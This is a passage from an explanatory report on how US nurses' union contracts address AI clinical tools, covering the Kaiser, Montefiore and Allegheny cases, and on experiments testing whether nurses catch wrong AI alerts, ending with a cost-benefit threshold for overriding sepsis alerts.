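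| Professional judgment | To let nurses keep using their own judgment | Use | Grievance and arbitration over an incident |
| No discipline for overriding | Not to punish a nurse for departing from an output | Use | Grievance and arbitration over the punishment |
| No replacement | Not to use AI to cut nursing jobs or staffing levels | Purchase and use | Grievance and arbitration over a layoff or a short-staffed shift |

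A hospital that has promised only to notify the union about a new AI tool can install it even if the union objects. Notice at least gives the union a chance to object. US labour law generally makes employers bargain over working conditions but leaves the choice of equipment to management, so nurses who want a say before the purchase need a contract clause that gives them one.

Such clauses differ in strength. Under a 2025 contract at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital on Long Island, nurses review AI technology before the hospital introduces it. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association, calls this a first for nurses' contracts in the state. She doesn't mention a veto in her summary, so managers may be free to introduce the technology even if nurses object. The 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in North Carolina is stronger if National Nurses United described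 it correctly to Healthcare Brew. The union said the hospital may not use AI without union approval. HCA, which owns Mission, would then seem to need the union's consent to introduce a scheduling tool like Timpani there, if the contract counts scheduling software as AI.

The University of California contract covers 25,000 nurses at 19 facilities until 2 January 2030, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The union says it gives nurses a part in selecting and designing AI tools. For a nurse in Melissa Beebe's position at UC Davis, this could affect which sepsis tool the hospital buys and what the alert looks like, but it wouldn't settle whether she may skip the blood draw.

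Nurses at Munson Hospital in Traverse City, Michigan, raised AI in contract talks before the hospital had bought any AI note-taking or diagnostic tools for nursing. James Walker, a nurse on the bargaining committee, worried about software that copies a blood pressure reading into the record when the cuff isn't on properly. The union said the tentative contract of June 2026 had "guardrails around AI and technology" but withheld the details until members voted, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026). Bargaining this early helps both sides, since the hospital has no investment to defend and the nurses can still influence the purchase.

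The most recent contract covers the use of AI as well as staffing. On 26 October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year deal that includes the hospital's first agreement on AI. The agreement is meant "to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment", according to Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*. This newspaper summary leaves open whether a nurse may act on a judgment that contradicts the software.

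About 15,000 New York City nurses went on strike in January 2026 with AI among their concerns. Thubron reports in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* that their three-year contracts included safeguards against AI. NewYork-Presbyterian was the last hospital system to reach a deal, a tentative agreement that Peltz (2026) reported for the Associated Press on 20 February. News reports described the safeguards only in general terms, which became a problem within months at another of the hospitals.

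### Discipline for an override

The summaries of these contracts don't mention any promise to protect nurses from discipline for overriding a tool. But union contracts usually require "just cause" for any discipline, which gives nurses some protection. If a hospital suspends a nurse for skipping a blood draw, the union can ask an arbitrator to decide whether the rule was reasonable, whether the nurse knew about it and whether the punishment was too harsh.

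Arbitrators have traditionally expected employees to follow an order first and file a grievance afterwards, unless the order is unlawful or dangerous. This works well enough for disputes about holiday dates, but a nurse will have drawn the blood or given the fluids long before anyone hears the grievance. A nurse who refuses, as Adam Hart did, would have to persuade an arbitrator that the order was dangerous, which could depend on medical evidence the nurse didn't have at the time. A clause protecting any override made in good faith would avoid much of that argument.

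### What an arbitrator can measure

A staffing dispute at NewYork-Presbyterian's children's hospital shows how much nurses can win under a contract clause. Nurses in a pediatric intensive care unit began documenting staffing levels in 2023. In February 2026 an arbitrator found that the hospital had broken the contract's staffing provisions more than 600 times in 17 months and awarded the nurses nearly $400,000. amNewYork's *NURSES STRIKE* (2026) attributes this account to the union and adds that the hospital was appealing in federal court. In July, a court affirmed a $275,000 understaffing award against the same hospital system, according to Human Resources Director's *Court affirms $275,000 nurse understaffing award against New York-Presbyterian* (2026).

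The February award works out to less than $670 per violation, which may well be less than the hospital would have paid another nurse for a 12-hour shift. The award came 21 months after the last violation it covered. "It shouldn't take years," said Sophie Boland, a nurse at the hospital.

An arbitrator can check a staffing ratio by comparing the number of nurses on a shift with the number in the contract. A clause that protects "clinical judgment" has no such number, so the union would have to show that a tool or protocol interfered with a particular decision. At Allegheny General, the promise about staffing ratios will probably be easier to enforce than the promise about judgment, unless the agreement says what nurses may do when they disagree with a tool or protocol.

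A joint committee can deal with problems that a grievance can't. If a sepsis tool misses more patients in one group than another, there may be no single incident to file a grievance over, but a committee with access to the hospital's data could ask for an audit. Most committees can only make recommendations, though.

### Kaiser and the Alliance

The best-documented agreement is between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's nurses, technicians and other staff. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) reprints the agreement and describes how the two sides reached it. The researchers watched the negotiations but could not attend management's private meetings, so they partly had to infer management's motives. Kochan had also presented ideas for involving workers to both sides beforehand, and both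 could comment on a draft of the report. That is a reason to discount somewhat its description of the deal as a "landmark", though the report openly describes what the agreement leaves out.

Seventeen union and seventeen management representatives held six meetings of two or three days each between May and August 2025. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before anyone proposes terms. They heard from AI experts and read about Duke's experience introducing decision-support tools on the front line. Some used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to sort the two sides' interests.

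The unions wanted workers involved from "inception", when someone decides which problem a tool should solve. They complained that Kaiser had bought tools before asking the people who would use them, or had asked and ignored the answers. They also wanted an inventory of the AI already in use. Managers replied that this might not be feasible because different parts of Kaiser buy their own technology.

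Management worried mainly about speed. Its representatives doubted that busy union members could assess unfamiliar products quickly, and some didn't want any more joint committees. One manager objected that nobody could define "inception" precisely, so a contract that used the word would lead to grievances. The unions answered that early consultation would save time, because workers would find design flaws before Kaiser had paid for them.

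Managers and unions both said they wanted a human in the loop, but they disagreed about what this required and about the word "override". Managers pointed out that licensed staff are already legally required to make clinical decisions and are accountable for them. Kochan and colleagues took this to imply that licensing was enough protection. The unions asked about workers without a licence, whose experience might also give them good reason to depart from an AI recommendation.

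The licensing argument is incomplete even for nurses. A licence makes a nurse answerable for her own judgment, but it doesn't let her cancel a test that physicians have ordered in advance or stop an employer from rating her lower for disagreeing with software.

The final text doesn't use the word "override". It requires AI to support clinicians' judgment and "professional practice", a phrase the negotiators added to include staff who aren't clinicians. It also calls for "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate", but doesn't specify which human, when the evaluation must happen, or who decides what is appropriate. A hospital could argue that it complies if a physician can cancel the order, and a nurse could argue that she needs some way to intervene herself. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the agreement's statement of values does not set "clear, enforceable guidelines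 or guardrails".

The agreement's practical provisions mainly set up ways to consult. A task force of five union and five management members will discuss technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets, and may also take up concerns about performance evaluation and corrective action. It can recommend, for example, that Kaiser stop penalising overrides, but can't require it to. More than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers will suggest uses for AI in their own departments. A dispute about one hospital's sepsis protocol would normally be handled locally.

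Kaiser also has a more concrete duty to inform the union of any new AI it will use to monitor productivity or performance, and disputes about this go through the local contracts. The negotiators spent little time on layoffs because an older agreement already protected workers when technology changed their jobs.

Bargaining over pay then broke down. The unions struck twice, and Kaiser abandoned national negotiations in favour of separate local ones. Each local contract still included the AI agreement as an addendum. Kaiser announced in April 2026 that workers had ratified 52 contracts covering more than 61,000 employees (Maui Now, *Kaiser Permanente reports Alliance Unions ratify new contracts to deliver wage increases*, 2026). The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, or by about August. Kochan and colleagues think it will need the executives who choose the technology, few of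 whom took part in the negotiations.

### Kaiser and the California Nurses Association

Kaiser has had a much more hostile dispute with the California Nurses Association, which represents about 25,000 of its nurses. The association's parent union, National Nurses United, has resisted hospital AI earlier and more forcefully than most US unions. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) traces this resistance to years of conflict over older software, including the electronic records system that Kaiser introduced in 2004. The union accepts that AI could help nurses but objects to how hospitals have used it.

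The association's contract with Kaiser already requires notice of new technology. The union says Kaiser doesn't always give it, so it asks members to report any new tool. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) reported that Kaiser declined to give journalists a list of its AI systems. Without one, neither the union nor an arbitrator can easily tell how often Kaiser has failed to give notice.

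Pressure from nurses has sometimes worked faster than a committee might have. In summer 2024, Kaiser began testing software that rated the empathy and tone of its call-centre nurses. Nurses organised a petition, and the test ended that November, though union representatives heard that managers might bring the software back. The union also says it stopped a pilot that would have used cameras to replace the staff who sit with confused patients. Neither result gives nurses a lasting rule that covers future tools.

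Pa Vue, a nurse and union representative, told The Markup that she had seen nurses get lower performance scores for going against software recommendations on the basis of their professional opinion. Kaiser would not answer detailed questions about its call-centre systems but said that people review and oversee any tools it uses there. If Vue is right, a ban on discipline could leave nurses unprotected, because an override could lower their scores without leading to a warning or a suspension. A clause that protects overrides would need to cover scores, coaching and promotion as well as formal discipline.

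The nurses held a one-day strike over AI in March 2026, and talks on a new contract began in early July. On 1 September they picketed 22 Kaiser sites to demand better staffing and a say in how Kaiser uses AI, according to KALW's *Kaiser nurses picket over staffing and AI* (2026). La Opinión's *Todos corren peligro* (2026) reported that the nurses said the talks had made little progress and their contract would expire at the end of the month. By early December, news outlets had reported neither a deal nor a new strike. When a contract expires without an extension, US labour law generally keeps its working conditions in place during bargaining, but the duty to arbitrate new disputes usually lapses. The notice clause could therefore still apply but be harder to enforce.

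Bargaining can also reduce clinicians' say in decisions. Kaiser's therapists belong to a different union and have negotiated for more than a year. In September, San Francisco supervisors objected to Kaiser's proposals in those talks, including one that would let it exclude therapists from clinical decision-making, according to KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health* (2026). Kaiser responded that it "does not use AI to make clinical decisions or replace licensed clinicians." It had said much the same in February in the Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser workers launch war against AI, protesting potential job losses* (2026). If Kaiser is confident of that position, it could write it into the contract, where an arbitrator could enforce it.

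### The layoffs at Montefiore

Nurses at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx returned from the New York strike on 14 February 2026. Five months later the hospital laid off 12 of them who worked in utilization review, examining patients' records to show insurers that care is medically necessary and that the policy covers it.

When the nurses returned from the strike, they had to use software from Datavant that speeds up sending records to insurers. They assumed it would help clear the backlog from the strike, but managers told them to keep using it after the volume of cases returned to normal, according to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026). On 28 May the hospital told all 12 nurses in a letter that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days, and promised to look for other suitable jobs for them under the union contract.

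The New York State Nurses Association says Montefiore replaced twelve nurses with AI and broke the contract they had just won. Montefiore calls the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and says the software is a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process" (Bronx Times, *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*, 2026). No ruling or settlement had become public by early December.

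The outcome could depend on how the contract defines AI. Datavant calls its product an AI platform on its website, but Ajita Mathew, a Montefiore nurse, said managers had told staff that it wasn't AI. The hospital's spokesperson did not address the question when Truthdig asked. If the clause covers only AI, a hospital may avoid it by buying simpler software that eliminates the same jobs. A clause that covers any technology would be harder to avoid, but hospitals would resist it because it would also cover ordinary office software.

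Calling the work "nonclinical" is a defence only if the clause is limited to clinical work. Sending a record to an insurer does not treat a patient, and a hospital has a reasonable case for automating it. But Marilyn Shuler, one of the nurses the hospital laid off, said her work included complex discussions of medication changes and discharge planning. Choosing which facts show that a patient needs another day in hospital can take a nurse's judgment, and a poor choice may lead the insurer to refuse the claim. Mathew said managers had told staff that "someone" would click on the relevant parts of the chart, but she couldn't tell whether this would be a nurse or a machine. If a clerk did it, there would still be a human in the loop, but one without the knowledge to notice what was missing.

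The five kinds of clause would have applied at different times. A clause requiring notice or review could have helped in February, when the software arrived and the nurses' work changed without explanation. By May, when the union learned of the planned cuts, only a promise not to replace staff would have helped much, because a right to override the software is no use to nurses who no longer work there.

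The World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026), which is hostile to the union's leadership, argues that the contract has "no meaningful protections against AI-led job losses". The union claims a breach, which assumes that the contract does have such protections. Both sides could cite the clause, and publishing its full wording would help other unions judge whether to copy it.

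### What hospitals promise on their own

Kaiser also wrote AI principles without the unions, under the acronym PROTECT: privacy-protecting, reliable, outcome-driven, transparent, equitable, customer-focused and trustworthy. They commit Kaiser to monitoring its tools, reducing bias as much as possible and giving explanations to users. An explanation could help a nurse decide whether an alert is wrong, but the principles don't specify who may override it or what happens afterward. Kaiser can also change the principles without asking anyone, and a nurse can't file a grievance over a principle that isn't in her contract.

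A committee at UC Davis Health reviews AI tools, but the health system's website is inconsistent about whether nurses share the final say once a tool is in use.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Its seven parts cover governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Training may help a nurse recognise a tool's limits, and monitoring may reveal an alert threshold that produces too many false alerts, but none of the seven parts is about a clinician's authority to reject an output. Under the guidance, hospitals would report safety events confidentially to an independent body. This may help other hospitals learn from an error without helping the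 patient or protecting the nurse who noticed it.

Clinical protocols are often clearer than AI policies about who can stop what. Toledo's standing order for lactate tests lets the physician cancel, but it needs a similar instruction for the nurse. For example, it could let a nurse who doubts the alert hold the test for 30 minutes, record the reason, recheck the patient and call a named physician. If nobody answered, the test would go ahead. A union could bargain for that wording, and an arbitrator could use the times and reasons in the patient's record to judge whether the nurse and the hospital had followed it.

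## Whether nurses can tell when the tool is wrong

The safety argument for overrides assumes that nurses tend to doubt the alerts that are wrong. A rule that lets a nurse hold a blood test for 30 minutes, for example, helps patients only if that is true. Researchers test this assumption by giving clinicians incorrect AI advice and counting how often they follow it. The results so far are mostly discouraging, though few of the subjects were practising nurses and hardly any had a patient in front of them.

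### The Ohio State experiment

In June 2025 three engineering researchers at Ohio State University published *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* in npj Digital Medicine. The university's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) calls the study one of the largest experiments of its kind. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses.

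Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, give their own account of the work. Each participant reviewed ten real cases from intensive care, as if monitoring the patients remotely. Every case came with a display of the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added to it:

- nothing
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
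- annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. These percentages aren't error rates, so a figure above 100% doesn't mean that participants got every case wrong.

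Showing the annotations beside a prediction hardly changed these results. Participants followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, even when the highlighted data didn't support it. Annotations alone shifted ratings in the same directions, but less strongly.

The worst finding for anyone relying on nurses to override a tool is that misleading predictions led participants to misjudge patients they assessed correctly without help. The algorithm struggled with these patients, and when participants saw its misleading predictions, they rated emergencies as non-emergencies and the reverse. Morey and colleagues conclude that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. They think the AI changed how participants assessed the patient, and they do not attribute the errors to laziness.

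Average performance can improve even when a tool does this kind of harm. Suppose a tool makes nine very accurate predictions for every badly misleading one, and each changes performance by the middle of its reported range, a gain of 60% for an accurate prediction and a loss of 108% for a misleading one. Performance would improve by about 43% on average, but one patient in ten would get a much worse assessment than with no tool.

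Morey and colleagues therefore want hospitals to test the tool and its users together before deployment, on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and to report the results for each group separately. A silent trial can't meet this standard because no nurse sees the tool's output. The researchers also warn that fixing the failures found in a test won't prevent the ones it missed. They have an interest in the recommendation because they developed a testing method, Joint Activity Testing, but a hospital could follow the recommendation without using their method.

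A sample of twelve licensed nurses is too small to show how experienced nurses would perform. Students may be easier to mislead. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and 9.6 points among students. But Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI mistake.

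### An older result with a biased model

The 2023 study that Assemblymember Bonta cited in support of AB 1979 tested 457 hospital clinicians. They were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who all diagnose patients in their work, and none took part as bedside nurses.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. They saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever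 the patient was 80 or older.

Clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. The Hospitalist reported that most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have. A ward nurse would make the equivalent mistake by accepting a false alert.

Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap explaining which parts of the X-ray led to the model's prediction. For the biased model, the heatmap highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, such as bones that looked thin with age. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice this, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the explanation. That was about two points less than the fall without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

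The survey ended in January 2023 and used an image classifier of a kind that predates today's AI systems. Participants were younger than average and answered online, with no patient to examine. The result is still relevant mainly because trials with newer AI have found the same pattern.

### Trials since 2025

Most of the recent trials have tested physicians. One exception is *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), a pilot study of 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians. Each subject read 21 fictional cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the advice, which was deliberately wrong in 11 of the cases. The subjects accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones.

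So they could tell the difference to some extent. If nurses treated sepsis alerts the same way, they would reject about 5 of the 30 true alerts on the illustrative ward and 48 of the 96 false ones, and accept the other 48 false alerts. About 91% of the alerts they rejected would be false, compared with 76% if they rejected alerts at random.

Real nurses might do better or worse than this. Choudhury and colleagues told subjects after each case whether the advice had been right, which seldom happens on a ward. Subjects judged diagnoses, which nurses don't usually make, and the researchers recruited them through a paid online panel without checking their licences. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which may make the subjects look more sceptical than they were. On average, subjects trusted the wrong advice less than the right advice but still accepted half of the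 wrong advice, so a nurse who has doubts won't necessarily act on them.

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) tested 223 physicians and nurses. Participants judged from photographs whether the skin around a wound had softened from moisture, a task much closer to nurses' daily work. A correct AI recommendation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, and a wrong one lowered accuracy. Being a nurse or a physician made no significant difference, but longer experience and relevant qualifications helped. It was unclear whether having the AI was better overall than working alone.

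Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the others across all six cases, so the loss on the three affected cases was probably larger.

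A more capable system may reduce distrust of correct output more than trust in incorrect output. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared how physicians reacted to OpenAI's o3 model working as an agent with tools and to a version without tools. Physicians distrusted correct output 53% of the time without the tools and 5% of the time with them. Their rate of trusting incorrect output fell only from 27% to 24%.

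The best counter-evidence comes from a study of sepsis treatment, though it again tested physicians rather than nurses. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult treatment decisions with AI advice that was often poor. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56% of the time, but would have done so only 32% of the time if they had always followed the AI. This doesn't show that they did better than they would have done alone. Sivaraman and colleagues think weak advice prompted these specialists to reconsider the case.

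There is little evidence from real care. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a live trial published in January 2026, physicians who had an AI assessment wrote notes that were practically indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't, which suggests that they weren't copying it. The trial included no deliberately planted errors. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviewed 13 reports on AI agents and found only two that evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care.

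### Why errors get past a nurse

At least four problems can keep a nurse from catching a wrong output. A more accurate tool would ease some of them and make others worse.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that it can lead people to act on bad advice or to overlook a problem because the system hasn't flagged it. The 10 septic patients on the illustrative ward who trigger no alert are at risk of being overlooked, since a nurse may take the lack of an alert to mean that they don't have sepsis.

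The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer of the errors when corrections took extra work. Paperwork after an override probably has the same effect on nurses.

A more accurate tool makes fewer mistakes, but people are more likely to follow each one. Tajima (2026) gives a simple model of this in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*. In it, a beginner doing a complex task follows the tool in a share R = 0.67 + 0.30A of cases, where A is the tool's accuracy, and the error rate is R × (1 − A).

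| Tool's accuracy | Wrong outputs the beginner follows | Errors per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 41 |
| 70% | 88% | 26 |
| 90% | 94% | 9 |

Patients as a group are much safer with the 90% tool, but the beginner is a much weaker safeguard when it fails. The exact numbers mean little for nursing, because Tajima fitted the effect of accuracy to experiments in which 3,502 lay people predicted the outcomes of speed dates, and assumed the effects of experience and complexity. In the model, people also follow right and wrong outputs equally often, whereas the nurses in Choudhury's study followed right ones more often.

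*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with 27 radiologists that shows how quickly people can become less vigilant after a tool has been reliable. The radiologists first read ten mammograms with suggestions that were always right. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Experience protected the radiologists only in part. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

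**Alert fatigue** has the opposite effect. After many false alarms, staff respond to alerts more slowly or stop responding. The home health nurse Maria began to delay her responses after three false alarms in a month, and staff at Duke cancelled 86% of the notifications from the hospital's earlier sepsis alert. The Duke figure may reflect fatigue, or staff correctly recognising needless warnings.

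Choudhury's study provides weak experimental evidence of fatigue. When the advice was wrong more than half the time, trust fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale over the 21 cases. But the decline appeared in only one of the two sets of cases, and lower trust doesn't necessarily mean a weaker response to alarms.

A hospital can't judge its nurses' vigilance from the number of bad alerts they dismiss, because a tired nurse who dismisses every alert will dismiss all the bad ones. More accurate alerts should reduce fatigue, because fewer would waste a nurse's time.

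A nurse can't check a tool's reasoning without knowing why it raised an alert. Sepsis Watch gave no reasons for its alerts, and a UC Davis nurse told Scientific American about vague alerts that led nowhere. If an alert for Melissa Beebe's patient had listed an abnormal white-cell count as its main reason, she could have pointed out that leukaemia also explained the count. Greater accuracy wouldn't solve this, because a more accurate tool can still give no reasons, and its rarer errors would be just as hard to trace.

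Whether an AI tool's reasons help depends on their form. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and highlighting the relevant parts of the image added less than a point, which was not significant. Written reasoning may do better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment that randomly assigned physicians to different explanation formats. Among the 101 radiologists who took part, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy the most, but a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*.

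A bedside nurse seldom has time to read a page of reasoning about an alert. A line such as "raised because of white-cell count and heart rate" is more realistic, and it gives the nurse something specific to dispute. However, the Ohio State annotations served a similar purpose and had less influence than the red bar.

**Loss of skill** is the problem with the least evidence. In *US Nursing Strikes Highlight Systemic Challenges* (Cuffari, 2026), Joe-Ann Fergus, who runs the Massachusetts Nurses Association, warned of clinicians who are "deskilled and cannot truly question the output." Reviews such as *Artificial intelligence in nursing* raise the same concern. The warnings in *Large language models in emergency medicine education* come from opinion and survey papers. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test the same nurses without the tool, both before they start using it and a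 year or two later.

The nurses who ran Sepsis Watch at Duke seem to have gained skill rather than lost it, probably because they read each chart before phoning. A tool may weaken nurses' skill if it replaces their assessment, but one that prompts them to make an assessment gives them practice. If skill does decline, it would probably decline faster with a more accurate tool, because nurses would have less reason to work through cases themselves. They would then be least prepared for the rare patient the tool got wrong.

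### What a nurse knows that the tool does not

Nurses can reasonably object that most of these experiments didn't let participants see the patient in person. A clinician reading a written case can't notice a change in skin colour or an unusual response, a limitation that *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* acknowledges in its own method. Adam Hart saw a dialysis catheter, but the Ohio State participants couldn't have seen one because everything they knew about the patient was on the screen.

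This suggests that some nurses' overrides deserve more trust than others. A nurse has good reason to reject an output when they know a fact missing from the software's data, such as a catheter or a cuff that has slipped off. A nurse who only interprets the same vital signs differently doesn't have that advantage and may be wrong.

In interviews for *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, intensive care nurses said they compare AI output with the monitor and then reassess the patient before acting. "I never apply something that I have not seen directly myself," one said. But people's accounts of their own vigilance are weak evidence, because automation bias often affects people without their noticing.

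CONCERN, Columbia University's early-warning system, provides better evidence because it doesn't depend on what nurses say about themselves. It uses machine learning to find patterns in nurses' charting that precede a patient's decline, according to the university's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. A worried nurse might take a blood pressure at two in the morning when the next reading isn't due until six, or add a comment to a result that looks normal. Each entry means little by itself, but the software can compare the pattern with those of many earlier patients.

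In a year-long trial with more than 60,000 patients, CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. The trial also found fewer deaths. CONCERN can give a warning before vital signs change, probably because nurses had already noticed something that the usual scores missed, perhaps without being able to name it. In slides about the system, Rossetti (2026) quotes a nurse who wants AI to leave room for judgment because "you're at the bedside, you're laying eyes on the patient."

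CONCERN is strong evidence that nurses' worry contains information about a patient's condition. This supports a nurse who escalates a patient whom another tool rates as low-risk. It is weaker support for a nurse who dismisses an alert, because the system learns from signs of concern, and a nurse who isn't worried about a septic patient may have missed the sepsis. CONCERN also uses patterns across many entries, so it isn't evidence that one nurse's hunch on one shift is reliable.

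If another tool labels a patient low-risk and the nurse therefore checks less often, the charting will resemble a stable patient's and CONCERN will have less to detect. A hospital that runs both tools should test whether one weakens the other.

### Designing a tool whose errors nurses can catch

One approach is to show how uncertain an output is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The trial can't show which cue helped. The traffic light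 will also mislead people when all three models share a mistake, and a green light on a wrong output could be as persuasive as the red bar at Ohio State.

The software can also withhold an output when it is too uncertain, as COMPOSER does for patients unlike those in its training data. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* reports a 2025 experiment that compared clinicians who saw every AI prediction with clinicians who saw only the more certain ones. The increase in false negatives matters for a sepsis alert because each one is a septic patient whom nobody treats. When the result is blank, a nurse should therefore assess the patient and not read the blank as a low score.

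Another option is to ask for the nurse's view before showing the tool's score. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that clinicians, even physicians, were more likely to defer to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment. A hospital could have nurses rate their concern from 0 to 10 during a routine assessment, then show them the tool's score. Asking again before every alert would take too long. The recorded ratings would also show whether nurses disagreed with the tool from the start or changed their minds after seeing its score.

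Making the advice vaguer is less promising. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians chose the best treatment 56% of the time with a plain recommendation and 43% of the time with less prescriptive advice. This may be because a clear recommendation is easier to dispute.

A hospital can test any design by planting errors in a simulation with its own nurses, but the errors have to be believable. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on time-critical care with 35 participants, made a quarter of the simulated system's recommendations wrong and put the errors in borderline decisions. The error rate was meant to be high enough to measure over-reliance but low enough that participants would keep trusting the system. *NAIL-G*, a proposed framework for AI in nursing, includes a similar measure for documentation, the rate at which audits detect AI errors in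 simulated or real notes.

For a sepsis tool, the simulation should include false alerts, true alerts and septic patients with no alert. It should also include details that only someone at the bedside would know, such as a catheter under the gown of a mannequin or an actor. The hospital would then count how many false alerts the nurses rejected, how many true alerts they rejected and how many septic patients they escalated without an alert. It would compare these results with the same nurses' performance without the tool. If the nurses noticed the catheter but missed errors in the laboratory data, the hospital could rely on them to object based on what they see at the bedside, and have a pharmacist or a second program check the data.

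## Whether overriding the tool makes care safer

Experiments suggest that nurses can, to some extent, tell correct alerts from incorrect ones. But a nurse whose overrides are nearly always right can still make care more dangerous, because the harm from one mistaken override may outweigh the benefit of dozens of correct ones.

### How sure a nurse has to be

Suppose that acting on an alert gains an amount B if the patient has sepsis and costs an amount C if the patient doesn't. B is the value of earlier treatment, and C covers pain, risk, expense and staff time. If the chance of sepsis is p, acting gains pB on average and costs (1 − p)C. Acting is right when the gain is larger than the cost, which works out as:

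p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of catching a case is 50 times the burden of a needless blood test, the test is worth doing when the chance that the alert is right exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. On the illustrative ward, 24% of alerts are right, which is twelve times that threshold. A nurse there who thinks an alert is probably false will usually be correct, but should usually draw the blood anyway.

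The nurse needs strong evidence against sepsis to justify skipping the test. Among patients with an alert, the odds of sepsis are 30 to 96, or about 1 to 3, and they would have to fall below 1 to 50. An observation would therefore have to be about 16 times as common in false alerts as in true ones to justify skipping the test. Seeing the patient chat comfortably probably isn't enough, because some septic patients look well at first.

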